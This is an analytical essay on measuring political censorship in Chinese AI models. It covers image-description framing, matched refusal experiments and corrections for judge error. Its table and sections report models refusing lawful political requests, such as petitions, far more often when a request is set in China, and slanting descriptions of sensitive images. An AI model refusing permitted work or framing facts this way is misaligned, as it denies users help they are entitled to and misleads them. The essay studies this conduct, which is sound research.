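The market explanation is the least tested. A Chinese bank or school might want a chatbot that avoids politics even if no law required it. Pan and Xu argue against this explanation because the gap between Chinese and American models shrank on less sensitive questions. That result is evidence against a general difference in what customers want, such as a taste for shorter answers, but not against a specific desire to avoid political trouble, because customers with that desire would also care most about the sensitive questions.

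When a model fails to recognise an image, the result can look like omission, but the failure also prevents the model from framing the image. Chinese models may have been trained on more pictures of Chinese events than Pixtral and Llama were, in which case they would frame more pictures partly because they recognise more of them.

### Sensitive and benign pictures

In their experiment on nine image-reading models, Yang and colleagues ran the best available test of whether the gap between countries is specifically political. They compared the models' framing of the sensitive subjects with their framing of the benign controls, such as the standard portrait of Mao.

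| Models | Framing, sensitive subjects | Framing, benign subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese models | 18.38% | 3.54% |
| Two other models | 5.92% | 0.37% |
| Gap | 12.46 points | 3.17 points |

The difference between the two gaps is

(18.38 − 5.92) − (3.54 − 0.37) = 9.29 points

or 9.28 before rounding. Suppose the Chinese models simply had a habit of writing grand, patriotic descriptions, or were worse at describing pictures in general. The gap should then have been about as wide on the portrait of Mao as on a photograph of a detention camp. Instead it was about four times as wide on the sensitive subjects, which suggests a cause that acts mainly on contested politics.

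The size of the effect is uncertain. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 17.8 points. With GPT-5.5, the difference is 4.7 points, which is not statistically significant.

The result also depends on measuring the gap in percentage points, which is larger on sensitive subjects. The ratio is larger on benign subjects, where the Chinese models framed 9.6 times as often as the others, compared with about 3.1 times on sensitive ones. The benign ratio is very unreliable because the non-Chinese models gave only two framed answers out of 540, and two more would have halved it. Still, if being Chinese tripled a model's framing rate on every subject, the gaps would be about 11.8 points on sensitive subjects and 0.7 on benign ones, and the test would still show a large difference between them. The test is therefore evidence against a cause that adds the same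 amount of framing everywhere, but much weaker evidence against one that multiplies whatever framing already exists.

The benign pictures do not closely match the sensitive ones. Of the 45 benign entries, 34 concern Hong Kong, Taiwan, Party leaders or Party symbols. None concern Xinjiang, Tibet or democracy movements, and only one shows a protest, so the comparison is partly between portraits and crowds. Pictures of foreign protests, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's test used as controls, would have matched many of the sensitive pictures better.

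The rates also combine answers about pictures with answers to text-only questions. They cover 16,416 answers, which is the whole experiment apart from the altered pictures. Of these, 2,808 were answers to questions that named a subject without showing a picture. About 1,025 of the roughly 2,250 framed answers, or 46%, came from these text-only questions.

Yang and colleagues avoid that problem with a separate measure, which counts answers that described the scene correctly and didn't refuse or frame, but left out the expected facts. The Chinese models gave such answers for 55.3% of sensitive pictures and 43.7% of benign ones. For the other two models, the rates were almost equal, at 41.3% and 40.7%. The gap between sensitive and benign pictures was therefore 11.0 points larger for the Chinese models under Opus, and 4.6 points larger under GPT-5.5. So omission was also more selective in the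 Chinese models, although the high rates on benign pictures show that most of it was ordinary incompleteness.

Politically skewed training data could still explain the differences, because official wording is concentrated on political subjects, as Waight and colleagues found in Chinese web pages. A model trained on this text would repeat the official account of Xinjiang but describe an ordinary portrait normally. A deliberate mandate would produce the same pattern. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish that regulation caused the gap, and that the language effect can't distinguish the influence of training text from that of later training.

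### The same request set in China and abroad

A text experiment from September 2026 controls the content of the request more tightly. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 lawful, nonviolent political requests in matched sets. Within each set, only the names of the cities and the government changed. One version might concern Suzhou and Chongqing, another Toronto and Vancouver, and another two invented towns. Half of the requests asked for help organising other people, for example with a petition. The rest asked for help with research or writing that one person could do alone.

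| Models | Refused, set in China | Refused, set abroad | Refused, invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain a jump from 24.0% to 86.1% on otherwise identical requests. A failure to understand the requests can't explain it either, since the text names the place and the task. In a separate Chinese-language test, the models correctly classified most of the requests as organising or not organising, including ones they had refused to help with.

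The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, by 22.9 points. No known rule requires this. It may reflect the same caution about repressive countries that the Oversight Board found in its test of American models. If a similar caution affects Chinese companies, a rough estimate of what remains is

(86.1 − 24.0) − (22.9 − 0.0) = 39.2 points.

A mandate could account for some or all of that remainder, but so could Chinese training data or customers.

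Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that could bring people together for collective action. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Chinese models, which refused 59.7% of requests to organise and 32.6% of the others. They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government. Training only on flattering state media would be unlikely to produce those refusals, so the pattern fits restrictions modelled on official censorship better than general loyalty to the state. But the American models showed a weaker version of it, refusing 15.0% of requests to organise and 0.5% of the others, so some of it probably comes from ordinary safety training.

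When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, setting a request in China changed the rate of explicit refusals by 42 points less than it had in English. Deflections, such as sending the user to official channels, made up 23% of the answers, compared with 2% in English. China's standard limits refusals as well as forbidden content. This might have encouraged companies to train their models to deflect in Chinese, the language their regulator tests, though no one has shown that they did.

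Liu and colleagues also ran a broader comparison to test whether Chinese models were especially reluctant to answer harmful political requests, compared with equally harmful non-political ones. The estimate was 18.4 points, but 24% of the possible ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four would produce a gap at least that large. Excluding GPT-4o and Gemini changed the estimate to −0.9 points. An audit that compares countries can therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which American models it includes.

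The matched requests avoid this problem because each model is compared with itself. They still don't identify the cause, since the place named in the request changed while the rule governing the company stayed the same.

### How errors by the judge change the gaps

In Yang and colleagues' sample of 200 human-labeled answers, at least two of the three experts found framing in 41. Opus flagged 21 answers, including 18 of those 41. Its precision was therefore 0.86 (18 of the 21 answers it flagged), and its recall was 0.44 (18 of the 41 answers in which most experts found framing).

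The experts also often disagreed with one another about framing. Any two of them gave the same answer 65% of the time. After a correction for chance, their agreement was 0.39, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.97 for refusal. The human majority is therefore an unreliable standard for framing, and some of the judge's apparent errors are in cases where reasonable people disagree.

Missing more than half the framing does not necessarily distort a comparison. Suppose two groups of models truly frame 30% and 10% of their answers, and the judge has a recall of 0.44 for both and never flags an unframed answer. It would report

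0.44 × 30% = 13.2% and 0.44 × 10% = 4.4%.

The ratio is still 3. The odds ratio shrinks from

(0.30/0.70) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 3.86

to

(0.132/0.868) / (0.044/0.956) ≈ 3.30

and the gap in percentage points falls from 20 to 8.8. Equal under-detection would therefore make the 9.3-point difference between sensitive and benign subjects an underestimate.

If the judge misses more slanted answers from one group than from the other, it can produce a gap where none exists. For example, if both groups slant 20% of their answers, but the judge detects 60% of the slanted answers from one and 30% from the other, the measured rates are 12% and 6%. One group then appears twice as slanted as the other, even though their true rates are the same.

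Yang and colleagues argue that their odds ratios should hold despite the judge's errors, but they assume that the judge's recall is equal for Chinese and other models, and their validation sample casts doubt on this. Opus missed 17 of the 35 framed answers from Chinese models and all 6 from the others, so they treat the odds ratio of 3.2 under Opus as an upper bound. GPT-5.5 missed 19 of the 35 and 3 of the 6, so its recall was about equal for the two groups.

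This imbalance could affect the main result on sensitive subjects. If Opus found 18/35 of the Chinese models' framing but only about 17% of the other models' framing, the gap on those subjects would vanish. A judge with that 17% detection rate would miss six out of six framed answers about a third of the time, so the sample can't rule it out. GPT-5.5's results are somewhat reassuring, because it also found a wider gap on sensitive subjects without the same imbalance, though its estimate was half as large.

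*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for correcting a judge's raw rate, using error rates estimated from answers that people have labelled:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of unframed answers that the judge leaves unflagged. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 1 of the 159 answers in which the majority saw no framing, so its specificity was about 0.994. Correcting for that specificity and for its recall in each group raises its reported rates from 14.4% and 8.9% to roughly 31% and 17%. The ratio between the corrected rates is about 1.8, close to the 1.6 calculated directly from the human labels. For Opus and the non-Chinese models, the correction gives no usable rate, because a recall of zero makes the denominator slightly negative.

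Even the corrected ratio is only a rough guide, since it depends on six answers from the non-Chinese models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a correction can go badly wrong when an auditor applies the same error rates to different models. The correction formula divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In that subject, a shared correction gave a confident but wrong estimate of which model was better. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with its uncertainty, before comparing the models.

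In an audit of political images, people should label many more answers from models whose answers rarely contain framing. If 5% of a model's answers contain framing, a random sample of 1,000 would yield about 50 examples. Auditors could also hide the models' names from the labellers, who might otherwise look harder for propaganda in answers from a Chinese model.

### The dispute over a neutral reference

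To check a model's answers for omission or framing, researchers need an account of what happened, and they have usually taken it from Western sources. *InfoOps Bench* justifies its China-critical claims as "factually grounded" because they appear in Western mainstream reporting and human rights documents. Yang and colleagues took many of their pictures from news outlets and human rights organisations, and both models they used as judges come from American companies. A defender of Beijing's position could object that such tests measure how far a model departs from a Western view of China.

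The objection has some merit when a test scores labels or legal status. *InfoOps Bench* includes the claim that Taiwan is a "de facto independent nation". A reader could accept that Taiwan has its own government and army and still dispute the word "nation". The benchmark also includes the claim that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. This claim describes an event documented by photographs, hospital records and witnesses, and a government's refusal to acknowledge the event doesn't make that evidence Western.

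Auditors can therefore base their scoring on documented facts, such as dates, places, arrests and deaths, rather than on contested terms. Yang and colleagues' rules partly do this, for example by allowing neutral reports of a court's verdict. But the choice of facts can still be one-sided. A test that required descriptions of a riot to mention injured protesters but not injured police would be biased, even if every fact it required was true.

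Control images show whether a model also omits facts from ordinary pictures, but they can't reveal a bias that exists only in the list of facts for sensitive ones. Yang and colleagues sorted pictures by their record of censorship. That sorting is easier to defend than the lists of facts, because people could accept it even if they disagreed about what a picture shows.

An auditor could answer more of the objection by applying the same rule to pictures that embarrass several governments, such as photographs of Tiananmen Square in 1989, the American prison at Guantánamo Bay and the destroyed city of Mariupol. If Chinese models softened their descriptions of only the Chinese pictures, and American models of only the American ones, a pro-Western reference would not explain the differences well. *Censorship Chokepoints* describes a similar pattern in refusals. In work by Noels and colleagues,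 Chinese models tended to reject questions about Chinese political figures, while the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused many questions about people born in Russia. No one appears to have published a comparable test with photographs.

The matched requests about Chinese and Canadian cities need no reference account, because the test only measures whether a model treats the same request differently. Unequal treatment isn't always wrong, though. Organising a petition can be dangerous in one country and routine in another, so a warning given for only one of them might be accurate. The method also detects refusals more easily than slanted descriptions. To test image-reading models, an auditor could use staged photographs of one march, changing only the flags and the writing on the placards, and compare how the models describe the crowd and the police.

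### Designs that could identify a cause

China's Interim Measures exempt internal and foreign-only uses, so the most direct comparison would be between several versions of one model. Suppose a Chinese developer tuned the same base model for a public chatbot in China, for the internal use of a Chinese company, and for customers in Europe. The public and internal versions would serve the same national market under different rules, so a difference between them would point to the mandate. A difference between the internal and European versions would point to the market or to other Chinese laws. The auditor would need to run all three without provider filters and with identical pictures, languages and system instructions.

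This design would not work if a developer used the same weights in every market, because finding no difference would not show that the rule had no effect.

Auditors could instead compare models released just before and just after a rule takes effect. Models change for many reasons, so the comparison needs a group that the rule doesn't cover:

effect = (change in covered models) − (change in other models)

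If framing rose from 8% to 17% in Chinese models and from 3% to 6% in comparable foreign ones, the estimated effect of the rule would be 9 − 3 = 6 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Comparing several releases from each company before the rule would show whether the groups had been changing by similar amounts.

Existing data are too limited to calculate how much of the difference comes from government rules. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's test that predates the Interim Measures, refused less often than the three later ones, while the non-Chinese models changed little over the same period. But with four Chinese models, the oldest would have the lowest refusal rate by chance a quarter of the time, and Pan and Xu say the comparison doesn't identify a cause.

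The four Qwen models that Yang and colleagues tested all came out after the Interim Measures. The last two came out on either side of a later rule, China's technical standard, which took effect in November 2025. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL that September and Qwen3.5 in November. This timing doesn't justify crediting the standard with the increase in framing between the two models. Framing had already tripled between the second and third models, and companies had been able to read drafts of the standard since 2024, so its effect may have begun well before November.

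Researchers could also take an open base model that reads images, train one copy on refusals and approved answers of the kind the Chinese standard calls for, and train another on ordinary answers of the same length. Comparing how the two copies describe photographs would show whether political training on text alone changes image descriptions. A difference would show that this training can have that effect, but not that any company used it. Waight and colleagues ran a similar experiment with state media text, but measured only written answers.

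To find out what companies did, outsiders would need their records, such as the annotation rules they submit to the Chinese authorities. A dated instruction to relabel pictures of a protest, followed by a change in the next release, would be stronger evidence of a mandate's effect than any comparison of outputs. If the same instruction predated the mandate, it would point to the company's own policy or to older censorship laws.
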